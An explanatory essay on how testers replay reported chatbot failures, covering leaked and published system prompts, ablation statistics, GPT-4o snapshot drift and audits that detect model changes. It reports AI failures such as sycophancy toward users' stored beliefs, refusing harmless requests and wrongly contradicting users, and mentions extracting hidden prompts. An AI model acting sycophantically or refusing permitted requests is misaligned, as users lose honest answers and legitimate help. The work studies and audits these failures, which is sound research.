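Recovering the same text repeatedly is some evidence that it is genuine, because invented text would tend to vary. In July 2025 Willison tried several ways of obtaining the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, got the same result each time and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. But repetition can't reveal a sentence that the model always leaves out, and it doesn't help show that the text is genuine if the model finds the same copy on the web each time, as may have happened with Grok 4 Heavy.

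Agreement between independent collectors is better evidence, since their accounts and settings are likely to differ. The researchers found 29 groups of near-duplicate files, which covered 66 of the 407. The other 341 had no duplicate in another collection, so most leaked prompts can't be checked this way, though the figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. To count as duplicates, two files had to share at least 85% of all the five-word sequences found in either, and two accurate copies with different tools switched on could easily fall short. The 341 also probably include most of Anthropic's published prompts, which need no confirmation.

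Collectors can also copy from one another. If two files contain the same time of day or the same typing error, they probably come from the same extraction. Files with the same rules but a different date, user location or set of available tools are more likely to come from separate extractions.

A genuine prompt may not be the one that was in use when a particular failure occurred. One recovered from Opus 4.7 in May would lack the October rule on children's medicine, and the researchers could not verify the dates of their leaked files. The tester also needs to know the account type, whether search and memory were on, and which other features were active, because the person who collected the prompt may have had a different one from the person who reported the failure.

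Collectors of leaked prompts sometimes edit what they publish. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, relays a message from Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who maintains system_prompts_leaks. Johnson had uploaded several files to make the Claude prompt more "human-readable", and the one closest to the original began with his own explanatory comments. Anyone who replayed a conversation using that whole file would give the model text that wasn't in the user's original conversation.

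Another way to check a prompt, whether leaked or published, is to test whether Claude's replies match a distinctive passage in it. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an invented exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the parent's request to Claude and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. Training on this example could have had the same effect, but the simpler explanation is that the passage was in the prompt Claude received. The match is little evidence about the thousands of other words around the passage.

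### Which failures each record could help to replay

The published prompts are most useful for investigating complaints about tone and refusals. If Claude scolded a rude user or refused to give a calorie target, the relevant rule is probably in the dated core prompt. Testers can give that text to the same model snapshot through the developer interface, as testers have in later experiments. The replay might still lack a reminder that Anthropic added during the original conversation.

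Some factual errors also fall into this group. The Opus 5 prompt contains a notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the model's training data ends. The developer interface doesn't include this notice, so Opus 5 might deny the suspension there.

The search instructions in the leaked Claude 4 text from May 2025 forbade quoting song lyrics "in ANY form". The published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that autumn had no rule about lyrics, and Willison treated the lyrics rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt as new in September 2026. Someone who investigated an earlier refusal to quote lyrics using only the published prompts might have attributed it to training, although an unpublished search instruction could have caused it.

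The published prompt is a poor substitute for the full context when a tester tries to reproduce failures of search and tool use. If Claude named a former prime minister as the current one instead of searching, or claimed that it could not open a calendar, its answer depended on the search instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools returned. A leaked prompt supplies a plausible version of the first two. The tester would still need working tools, because describing a calendar tool without connecting a calendar causes other failures. The tester also usually can't recover the original search results.

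Passages that appear in both the published and leaked prompts are the safest to test when attributing a failure to specific wording. A tester can remove the passage from the short published prompt and then from the long leaked one, measuring the failure rate each time. If the rate falls by about the same amount in both, the unconfirmed text probably has little influence on that failure. If it falls only with the long prompt, the result depends on about 17,000 words that Anthropic has never published.

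## Replaying failures with and without the system prompt

A tester who has a published or leaked system prompt can run an ablation on the whole prompt. The tester sends the same messages to the same model snapshot many times with the prompt and many times without it, keeping everything else constant, and compares the failure rates.

Sometimes a system prompt fully explains a reported failure. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern describes a user who said the Claude 4 models couldn't suggest even simple corrections to his blog posts. Gwern doubted this and traced the problem to the user's own old ChatGPT system prompt. More often, a prompt changes the failure rate, and the tester has to estimate by how much.

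### The difference in failure rates

Suppose the model fails in 30 of 100 replays without the prompt and in 12 of 100 with it. The estimated effect is the difference in rates, 18 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for it is

(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ]

where p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates without and with the prompt, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of replays. Here the interval runs from about 7 to 29 points, so the prompt very probably helps, but the benefit could be small or large. With 20 replays in each condition, 6 failures against 2 would be a difference of 20 points, with an interval from about −4 to 44. The tester couldn't rule out that the prompt does nothing.

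*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested a system prompt change on small tool-using models that tend to repeat a call that has just failed. Adding a prohibition to the prompt changed the rate of exact repeats by −17 points (interval −44 to +12) on 24 tasks. The paper warns against reading much into the mechanism, since the instruction may simply have made the models more careful in general.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

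n = 7.84 × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₀ − p₁)²

replays in each condition. That is 290 if the prompt lowers the rate from 30% to 20%, and about 2,300 if it lowers it from 2% to 1%. Most failures that people post as screenshots are probably closer to the second case.

The replays also have to vary, because if the software always picks the most probable token, twenty replays of one message amount to a single observation. *Feedback That Backfires* found an extreme version of this, where deleting a failed step restored the exact context that had produced it. Alternating the two conditions is also better than running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because the service may change overnight.

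### Old and new models with old and new prompts

When an operator releases a new model and a new prompt together, a two-by-two design can separate their effects by testing every combination, as in this invented example:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 34% | 10% |

Under the old prompt, the new model fails much more often than the old one, but the new prompt offsets most of this increase. Compared with the old prompt, the new prompt raises the old model's failure rate by 2 points and lowers the new model's by 24. Users of the product would see only the combined effect of the two changes, a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 10%, which looks like a slight deterioration.

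The gap between those two effects is the interaction:

(10 − 34) − (6 − 4) = −26 points

When the interaction is far from zero, the prompt's effect differs between models, so a tester has to say which model a reported effect refers to. The interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference between two rates, because all four rates contribute error. With 100 replays in each cell, the interval for the interaction in this example extends about 13 points either way.

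Large interactions of this sort do seem to occur. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse questions about biological research, and repeated part of the test under different system prompts. Refusal rates varied across the prompts by 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for other companies' models, so the same change of wording could barely affect one model and greatly change another's refusal rate. These figures may be imprecise, because they are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each rate rests on few answers, and the gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy rates tends to exaggerate the true spread. Anthropic's rates were also at what the paper calls a ceiling, which left them little room to move. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a range of 86.7 points.

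### Claude's failures with the published prompts loaded

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, tested the published prompts more directly in *Chunky Post-Training*. They studied failures that arise from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the training data from many separate datasets, and a model can pick up accidental patterns in them. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Training that rewards a model for correcting users may have taught it to disagree with questions in this form.

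The researchers built a program that searches for such failures. It combines features of a message, such as its language or subject, and has one model write messages with those features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores how badly each answer fails. Features of messages that lead to high scores become more likely in the next round. The searches used the models through their developer interfaces, generally without a system prompt.

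For the Claude models, these shares of the search's 75 final outputs were clear failures:

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |

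The 100% figure for Sonnet 4.5 means that the search tried thousands of candidates and ended with 75 harmless requests that Sonnet refused. These rates therefore don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

To check that the failures weren't flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 messages from each search, reworded each 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except for the mathematics failures, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

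They then loaded Anthropic's published system prompts and repeated both the search and the resampling. The prompts greatly reduced both the failure rate and the reproducibility of the failures found, but eliminated neither. Outsiders using the developer interface without a prompt may therefore find failures that Claude's app users seldom meet. But it would be a mistake to dismiss a finding because it doesn't recur in the app, when the same weights still fail for developers who supply no prompt.

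The search ran again with the prompts loaded, so the two configurations were not tested on identical messages. This avoids exaggerating the benefit of the prompt, as replaying only the messages that the search found to fail without it would. Those messages will tend to fail less often under any other configuration, even one that is just as error-prone overall, because each configuration has its own weak spots. Public failure reports are biased in the other direction, because people post messages that failed under the operator's prompt. A tester can reduce the bias by collecting failures under both configurations and replaying each set under the other.

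Exact wording also matters more than the average results suggest. In 20 trials of each question, Haiku 4.5 always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Someone who retyped a reported question from memory could therefore see the failure rate drop from 100% to 0% with the same system prompt.

The reason the published prompts helped is less clear. Some of their detailed instructions about good behaviour may directly counter the failures. But extra text of almost any kind might also help. Murray and colleagues found this in a related experiment with Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true statements about who invented what, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers put sample exchanges before the question, the error became rarer whatever the exchanges contained. Even examples of the model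 correctly rejecting false claims about inventions, the kind of training data that had taught it the habit, reduced the error. The researchers guess that the model had learned the habit from short questions with nothing before them, so any added context moved it away from the conditions of its training.

Comparing a prompt with no prompt doesn't show that the prompt's instructions caused the difference in failure rate. A third condition, with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the prompt, would help. If the irrelevant text lowered the failure rate as much as the real prompt did, the real prompt's wording would be a poor explanation for the drop.

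### ChatGPT-, Gemini- and Claude-style prompts in PersistBench

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect when they replaced one company's style of prompt with another's. Their benchmark tests how models use stored memories about a user. The failures it covers include cross-domain leakage, where a memory distorts the answer to an unrelated question, and sycophancy, where the model agrees with a belief in the user's memories when it should answer objectively. The main experiments placed the memories inside a system prompt modelled on text that outsiders had extracted from ChatGPT.

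For the comparison, the researchers ran 50 samples of each kind with this prompt and with two others in the style of Gemini and Claude. They shortened the prompts by removing instructions unrelated to the benchmark. The shares of samples that failed were:

| Failure and prompt style | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, ChatGPT style | 12% | 38% | 54% | 74% | 62% |
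| Leakage, Gemini style | 16% | 38% | 56% | 64% | 52% |
| Leakage, Claude style | 8% | 50% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| Sycophancy, ChatGPT style | 58% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sycophancy, Gemini style | 58% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy, Claude style | 58% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pulipaka and colleagues concluded that the choice of prompt had no systematic impact, which is fair because no style is consistently better. But 50 samples are too few to exclude moderate effects on particular models. Sonnet 4.5's leakage rate was 12 points higher with the Claude-style prompt than with the ChatGPT-style one. If the two rates are treated as coming from separate samples, the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 31 points. The study tested all the prompts on the same samples, so a matched-pairs analysis might narrow the interval.

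The rates of 100% are also less informative than they look. The benchmark asks for three answers to each leakage or sycophancy sample and counts the sample as failed if any of them fails. If each answer fails independently with probability q, the sample fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)³

A prompt that lowered q, the chance that a single answer fails, from 90% to 70% would lower the three-answer score only from 99.9% to 97.3%. Someone replaying a single answer would see a much larger improvement. In practice, answers to the same sample tend to fail together, so the formula overstates the gap between one answer and three. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 36% for a single answer and 59% for three, compared with 74% if the answers were independent.

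The researchers used a bootstrap to account for this clustering in their confidence intervals on the full benchmark. They repeated the following procedure 1,000 times. They drew samples at random with replacement, kept all three answers to each sample together, and recalculated the failure rate. The middle 95% of the resulting rates formed the interval. Anyone who replays 50 reports 20 times each should do something similar, because 1,000 answers to 50 messages carry less information than answers to 1,000 different messages.

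### Why one experiment found an effect and the other did not

Murray and colleagues compared a prompt with no prompt, while Pulipaka and colleagues compared three prompts and never tested without one. If much of the benefit comes from having some text before the question, every condition in PersistBench would already have that benefit. The shortened prompts also make it a weaker test than swapping the companies' full prompts, which can run to many thousands of words.

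The failures differ too. A question about 5+8 contains almost nothing to guide the model, so a few paragraphs of instructions can easily change how it reads the question. In PersistBench, the memories that mislead the model are in the prompt itself and stay there when the surrounding instructions change. In a separate control, Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories with those of randomly chosen other samples, and sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

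General instructions about tone and formatting may have little to do with memory. The researchers had more success with a prompt that told models to check whether each memory was relevant and not to treat a user's beliefs as facts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. System prompts can therefore matter, but PersistBench suggests that when a user's memories drive a failure, a tester who substitutes a similar general-purpose prompt will probably reproduce it more faithfully than one who leaves out the memories.

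### The brevity instruction in Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic used ablation to find a harmful line in the prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, followed weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse. The company traced them to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
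| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Brevity instruction in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Opus 4.7 wrote at greater length than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to "≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". Weeks of internal testing had shown no deterioration, so Anthropic shipped the instruction alongside Opus 4.7. When it investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew it.

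This amounts to a two-by-two test of two models, each with and without the instruction. The drop was about the same on both models, so on that evaluation the instruction's effect depended little on the model. Users who had moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April could not have separated the effects of the new weights and the new instruction, because they got both together. People still using Opus 4.6 got only the new instruction, which made them a natural comparison group.

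The evidence for attribution is better than in most of the earlier cases, but Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give an interval for the result. If the drop was three percentage points, for example from 60% of tasks solved to 57%, detecting it would take about 4,200 independent attempts in each condition. Repeating the same tasks in both conditions could reduce that number. A programmer who tried a task twenty times with and without the line would have had almost no chance of seeing the difference. The tests run before launch found no problem, which also shows how much a negative finding depends on the choice of tests.

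Anthropic attributed the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing one line from the full prompt measures its effect only alongside the rest of that prompt. The same line might have a smaller or larger effect in a short prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with between 1 and 20 rules in their system prompts, and found that pass rates fell quickly towards zero as rules were added. Some decline is unsurprising, since a model that obeyed each rule 90% of the time, independently, would obey all twenty in only 12% of its answers. Newer models may handle many rules better, but a tester still shouldn't assume that a line has the same effect in a prompt of 50 words as in one of 20,000.

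The brevity instruction didn't exist in early March, so it can't explain the complaints that began then. A replay with the right system prompt would have missed both other changes. The developer interface was unaffected, so testers using it would have got normal answers and could reasonably, but wrongly, have blamed Claude Code's prompt. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. It then deleted older reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A tester who pasted the same request into a fresh session would not have triggered it.

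Anthropic's evaluations and its employees' own use also failed to reproduce the problems at first. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause, even with access to the code.

It is unclear whether the withdrawal was complete. InfoQ (2026) relays a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the announcement. The user may have seen different wording on the same subject, or an older version of the program.

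### What a replay cannot restore

The most basic thing testers lack is often the old model. Once a company retires a snapshot, they can't run half of the two-by-two design. In the invented example above, a tester with only the new model would correctly find that the new prompt lowers that model's failure rate by 24 points, but couldn't discover that the same prompt had slightly raised the old model's failure rate. Even a snapshot that is still available may not be enough, since its answers can change without any visible change to the prompt.

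Researchers may also be unsure what text the model received in the replay without a system prompt, because some developer interfaces add hidden text. GPT-5, for example, could state the current date, which suggested that the interface had supplied it.

A tester who has the original search results can save them and give the model the same text in every replay, but this works only if the model sends the same query each time. Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion, and xAI then instructed it not to rely on his views. That instruction should change the model's queries, and the saved results won't cover the new ones. Running live searches in both conditions avoids this problem, but the results then come from the current web, which may have changed since the original failure.

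Tools cause a similar problem, because the program around the model may do things that neither the user nor the prompt mentions. Users quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude Code passed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. A replay that sent the whole task to Opus could succeed where the original had failed, even with an identical system prompt.

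Users can sometimes export their memories, but they may not know which ones the software selected for a given answer. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this selection can determine the result. When they gave models only the memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold, raising that threshold from 0% to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to 0%. Disabling memory lowered average sycophancy to about 30% in five models, although the automated judge still received the memories and may have counted accidental agreement as failure.

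Earlier turns also affect the failure rate. GPT-5.2 failed to properly use relevant memories in 26% of samples when the question came alone, and in 46% when it followed several turns of related conversation. A tester who had only a screenshot of the final exchange would replay the question alone, which is the easier version.

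## A pinned GPT-4o model that answered differently nine days later

In March 2026, Himmelreich tested a dated GPT-4o snapshot twice, with default settings and no system prompt, and got clearly different answers (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026). This setup would seem to remove most of the confounds that an outsider can control. He came across the change while replicating a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), who had found that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than GPT-4o.

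In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In both studies, Himmelreich used OpenAI's developer interface to send the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the message "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", then asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich collected 1,000 answers on 5 March and another 100 on 14 March, as the baseline for an experiment with other wordings. OpenAI's responses listed the same model version on both dates.

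| GPT-4o's answer | Original study | 5 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, pull the lever | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Discussion without a clear answer | 26.1% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Number of answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If "yes" had been a reported failure, its rate would have halved in nine days, and nothing in the tester's records would have explained why.

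### Is the difference larger than chance?

The usual check is a two-proportion test. It divides the difference between the rates by the size of difference that random sampling would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, and p the rate for both sessions combined. There were 317 yes answers out of 1,100, so p is 28.8% and the denominator is 4.75 percentage points. The difference is 16.3 points, so z is about 3.4. If the true rate had been the same on both dates, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about six times in 10,000. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 9 to 24 points.

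The test assumes that the answers are independent draws, with one fixed probability of "yes" on each date. Himmelreich lists this assumption as a limitation because all the answers come from one model. The 5 March session shows no drift, with either 75 or 76 yes answers in each 250-answer quarter. Independent draws would produce counts this even only about once in 750 sessions. But the kind of dependence that would exaggerate the March difference is clustering, and the quarters show no sign of it.

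Variation between sessions is a bigger concern, since there were only two. OpenAI might run the snapshot on several groups of servers that differ slightly, and each session might have reached a different mix of them. If the yes rate ordinarily varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the March difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. In that case, the difference could have arisen without any particular change between 5 and 14 March. Testers would still have a problem, because the rate in one session would be a poor estimate of the rate in the next.

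### GPT-4o answered less often

Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer. The share of answers without a clear yes or no rose from 28% in the original study to 49% on 5 March and 69% on 14 March. Among the clear answers, 57% were yes in the original study, 59% on 5 March and 45% on 14 March. The 14 March figure is 14 out of 31 answers, and that sample is too small to distinguish 45% from 59%.

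This fits Himmelreich's suspicion that OpenAI changed its safety filtering or some other part of the serving layer. But the large shift was confined to one model and one question, and a filter applied to all of OpenAI's models should have affected other answers too. The reasoning model o3 refused the trolley question in 12.3% of answers on 5 March and 12% on 14 March. In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge, o3-mini refused 88.5% and then 86% of the time, and GPT-4o answered no 96% and then 97% of the time. The cause could have been a filter specific to GPT-4o, a hidden instruction, slightly different weights under the same name, or a change in how the servers compute. The two-proportion test can't distinguish between these causes, because its only inputs are four counts.

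The question was also unusually sensitive to small changes. On 14 March, GPT-4o answered yes all 100 times when the message described the scenario in full, and 99 times when the question was whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". With either wording, the same hidden change might have gone unnoticed. Asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" again produced 14% yes answers, which is some evidence that the low rate that day wasn't due to chance.

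Himmelreich plans to release his data, which include answers requested under the undated name "gpt-4o". That name pointed to the same snapshot, so looking for a similar drop in those answers would be a useful second check.

### The system fingerprint

Responses from Chat Completions, OpenAI's older developer interface, can include a short code called system_fingerprint, which is meant for this situation. Himmelreich writes that he did not record it. He calls the instability "unnerving" and wants future studies to log the code for every response. His planned release is supposed to contain "full API request/response pairs", so it would be worth checking them for the code.

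OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the fingerprint together with the seed, a number that makes the random choice of tokens mostly repeatable. If the fingerprint changed between two requests, the outputs might differ because OpenAI had changed its systems. A mirrored copy of the accompanying notebook, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. Different fingerprints on the two March dates would therefore have been evidence that OpenAI had changed something, but wouldn't have shown which of these it was. Identical fingerprints would have been evidence against new weights, but OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the fingerprint also covers filters and hidden prompts.

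One model can also have several fingerprints at once. *AI model fingerprints are not unique* describes a developer's attempt to use them to track updates. He sent four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, got one code three times and another once, and concluded that fingerprints were fairly useless for this purpose. Someone with hundreds of answers could still use them by calculating the yes rate separately for each code. If the rate was 30% for one code and 14% for another during the same hour, the date would be irrelevant, and the difference would be between two configurations running at the same time.

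The fingerprint is becoming harder to get. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated in its Chat Completions reference. OpenAI calls a model deprecated when it has announced the model's retirement but the model still works, so some responses may still include the field. OpenAI's *Chat*, another copy of the reference, lists the field as optional and recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists 39 fields for a response from the newer interface, and the fingerprint isn't one of them. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found that the seed was deprecated in the old interface and missing from the new one. Researchers who switch to Responses, as OpenAI recommends, therefore can't log what Himmelreich advises.

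### Supplying no system prompt

Himmelreich sent no system prompt, but GPT-4o may still have received one. When Willison tested GPT-5 through the developer interface on 15 August 2025, it gave the correct date, which showed that OpenAI was adding at least some text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a version of this text that described GPT-5 as an assistant accessed through an API and said that code might have to parse its output. It also set "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 for its current setting, without suggesting a number, it answered about 3 out of 10. This is fairly good evidence for the oververbosity line, although similar text had already leaked from ChatGPT and GPT-5 might have been trained on it.

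A hidden prompt that contains the date changes every day without anyone editing it, so two sessions nine days apart would never have the same full context. A different date seems unlikely to make GPT-4o refuse a moral dilemma, but its answers to this question varied widely with small changes in wording. Willison's result is about GPT-5, and GPT-4o may have received no such text. Asking the model for the date at the start of each session would be an easy check, but it would miss a hidden prompt that doesn't contain a date.

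Researchers may also misread the logs. A response from OpenAI's newer interface has an "instructions" field for the system message, which is empty in OpenAI's example. An empty field probably means that the developer supplied no system message, but OpenAI may still have added one.

Coding agents add their own instructions. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, injects a system prompt that includes an instruction to make interfaces look "premium" and modern. Mehta recovered this prompt and gave it, unchanged, to Claude Code. Average visual quality rose from 3.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but the applications worked no better. A single paragraph paraphrasing the design advice produced the same improvement.

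Someone who compared applications built in Antigravity and Claude Code from the same written request could therefore credit Google's model for good design that came from Google's prompt. The paragraph may also have made the applications less reliable. With Claude Opus 4.7 at the higher of two reasoning settings, only 1 of 6 runs that received it worked perfectly at the first attempt, compared with 16 of 18 in the other conditions. Six runs is a small sample, and Mehta added them after the main experiment. But a user whose applications wouldn't start would have had little reason to suspect advice about colours and fonts. Mehta does not reprint the full prompt because it belongs to someone else, so other researchers would have to recover it themselves.

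### How a two-sample test works

Himmelreich found the change by accident. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a method for looking on purpose. It tests whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. One collection might come from the weights that a company has published and the other from a service that claims to run them. It also works with a single service at two different times, which is the only option for a model like GPT-4o whose weights are private. The steps are:

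1. Choose a set of messages. In the main simulations these were 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with a request to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect several answers to each message from both sources, for example ten, with random sampling switched on.
3. Score the similarity of every pair of answers to the same message. The score is the number of positions at which the two texts have the same token. Counting words instead, "Yes, one person will die" and "Yes, five people will die" match at three positions out of five.
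4. Average these scores for pairs within the first collection (A), for pairs within the second (B) and for pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance between the collections, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is A + B − 2C. It is near zero if answers from different collections resemble each other as much as answers from the same one.
5. Put all the answers together, deal them at random into two new collections and recalculate the distance. After a thousand such shuffles, see how often chance alone gives a distance as large as the real one. If it does so in fewer than 5% of shuffles, report a change.

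As a simplified example, suppose two of the March answers count as similar if they fall in the same row of the table above. Two different answers from 5 March match 27.7% of the time, two from 14 March 31.6%, and one from each date 27.6%. The distance is 27.7 + 31.6 − 2 × 27.6, or about 4 points. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand should give a distance that large. Shuffling assumes that any answer could equally well have come from either date, so this result has the same weakness as the two-proportion test if rates vary between sessions.

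With ten answers per message and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the altered versions of open models that Gao and colleagues tried. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. The test detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test messages were encyclopedia text.

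Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They set the false alarm rate at 1%, so fewer than one false alarm was expected by chance. The test flagged 11 services. One was as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

None of the main experiments changed a system prompt. A prompt edit also alters the distribution of answers, so the test could detect one, but only if the edit affects answers to the test messages. The instruction behind Grok's South Africa replies in May 2025 affected unrelated questions, so Wikipedia fragments would probably have revealed it. The February instruction about Musk and misinformation would have had little effect on a paragraph about a British bank. The detection rate for quantization can't be used to estimate how likely the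 test is to detect either edit.

The test also needs a baseline from before the change, so someone has to collect answers regularly. A monitor would need about 100 answers to the same question in each session to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 14%, like the one in March. Daily comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Using the 0.1% level would reduce that to one every two or three years, but each session would then need about 215 answers.

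### Later tests and prompt changes

Researchers have since developed other tests, some of which examine changes more like prompt edits. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of texts that a model writes at different times, including 2,000 invented reviews from each OpenAI model. It also uses a Llama 3 model to check whether the method can detect subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips extra text into the model's input. This resembles a hidden prompt edit because the weights stay the same. To simulate a change that happens while the tester is still collecting answers, the study replaces part of one model's output with another's.

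Zhu and colleagues proposed the Rank-based Uniformity Test in 2025, and *DiFR* (2025) summarises it. For each message, the test draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the service's answer among the local ones according to the local model's probabilities. If the service runs the same model in the same way, all ranks should be equally common. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-4o because they have no local copy.

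*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make regular monitoring cheaper. It lists system prompt changes among the things that can alter a service, but its formal hypothesis concerns only whether the model's weights have changed. An alarm caused by a new system prompt would therefore count as a false positive, although a user would want to know about it. The paper's experiments cover fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a model) and live services.

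*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance as Gao and colleagues to the tools that a model chooses. It sorts responses into categories and compares how often each occurs, much as in the trolley example above. This could be a good way to detect edits to tool instructions, which make up most of the text in Claude's leaked prompts. But a model with new weights might also choose different tools. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap test for relays, services that pass users' requests to another company's model.

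These methods compare outputs, so none of them alone can distinguish a prompt change from a weight change. A new instruction to be cautious could raise the share of answers without a clear yes or no from 49% to 69%, and further training in caution could produce a statistically identical change. Swapping prompts on a fixed model can separate the two causes, but outsiders can't do this when they can't see or remove the existing prompt.

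The input token count returned with each response might help distinguish a changed hidden prompt from new weights. If OpenAI includes hidden text in the count, an added instruction would raise the count for the same question, whereas new weights normally wouldn't change it. A constant count would prove little, because OpenAI might not count hidden text, or the new wording might be the same length as the old.

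## Proposals and rules for publishing and recording system prompts

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a chatbot's answers have changed, but they usually need the operator's help to find out whether its system prompt has changed. Some researchers and commentators want operators to publish their prompts. The US government and the European Union have drawn up rules that let officials obtain some of them. A prompt without dates is of limited use for reproducing a reported failure.

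### Calls for public prompts

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote *Make The Prompt Public* after xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025. The group argues for publishing system prompts mainly because someone who wants to slant a chatbot's answers at short notice will usually edit the prompt, and other people can notice the edit if the prompt is public. The group also cites Google's Gemini, which added racial diversity to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers, and blames a line in the prompt that called for different genders and ethnicities in every picture of people.

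A company with a longer-term plan could train the bias into the model instead, so the AI Futures Project also wants companies to publish specifications like OpenAI's Model Spec. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to publish both system prompts and specifications, and argues that a mandate in one large market would force companies to be open worldwide. This is plausible if a company uses the same prompt everywhere, but it could run different prompts in different countries.

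In a footnote, the group mentions the suggestion that someone inserted the South Africa instruction through a peripheral tool. It writes that prompt transparency would be a "red herring" in that case.

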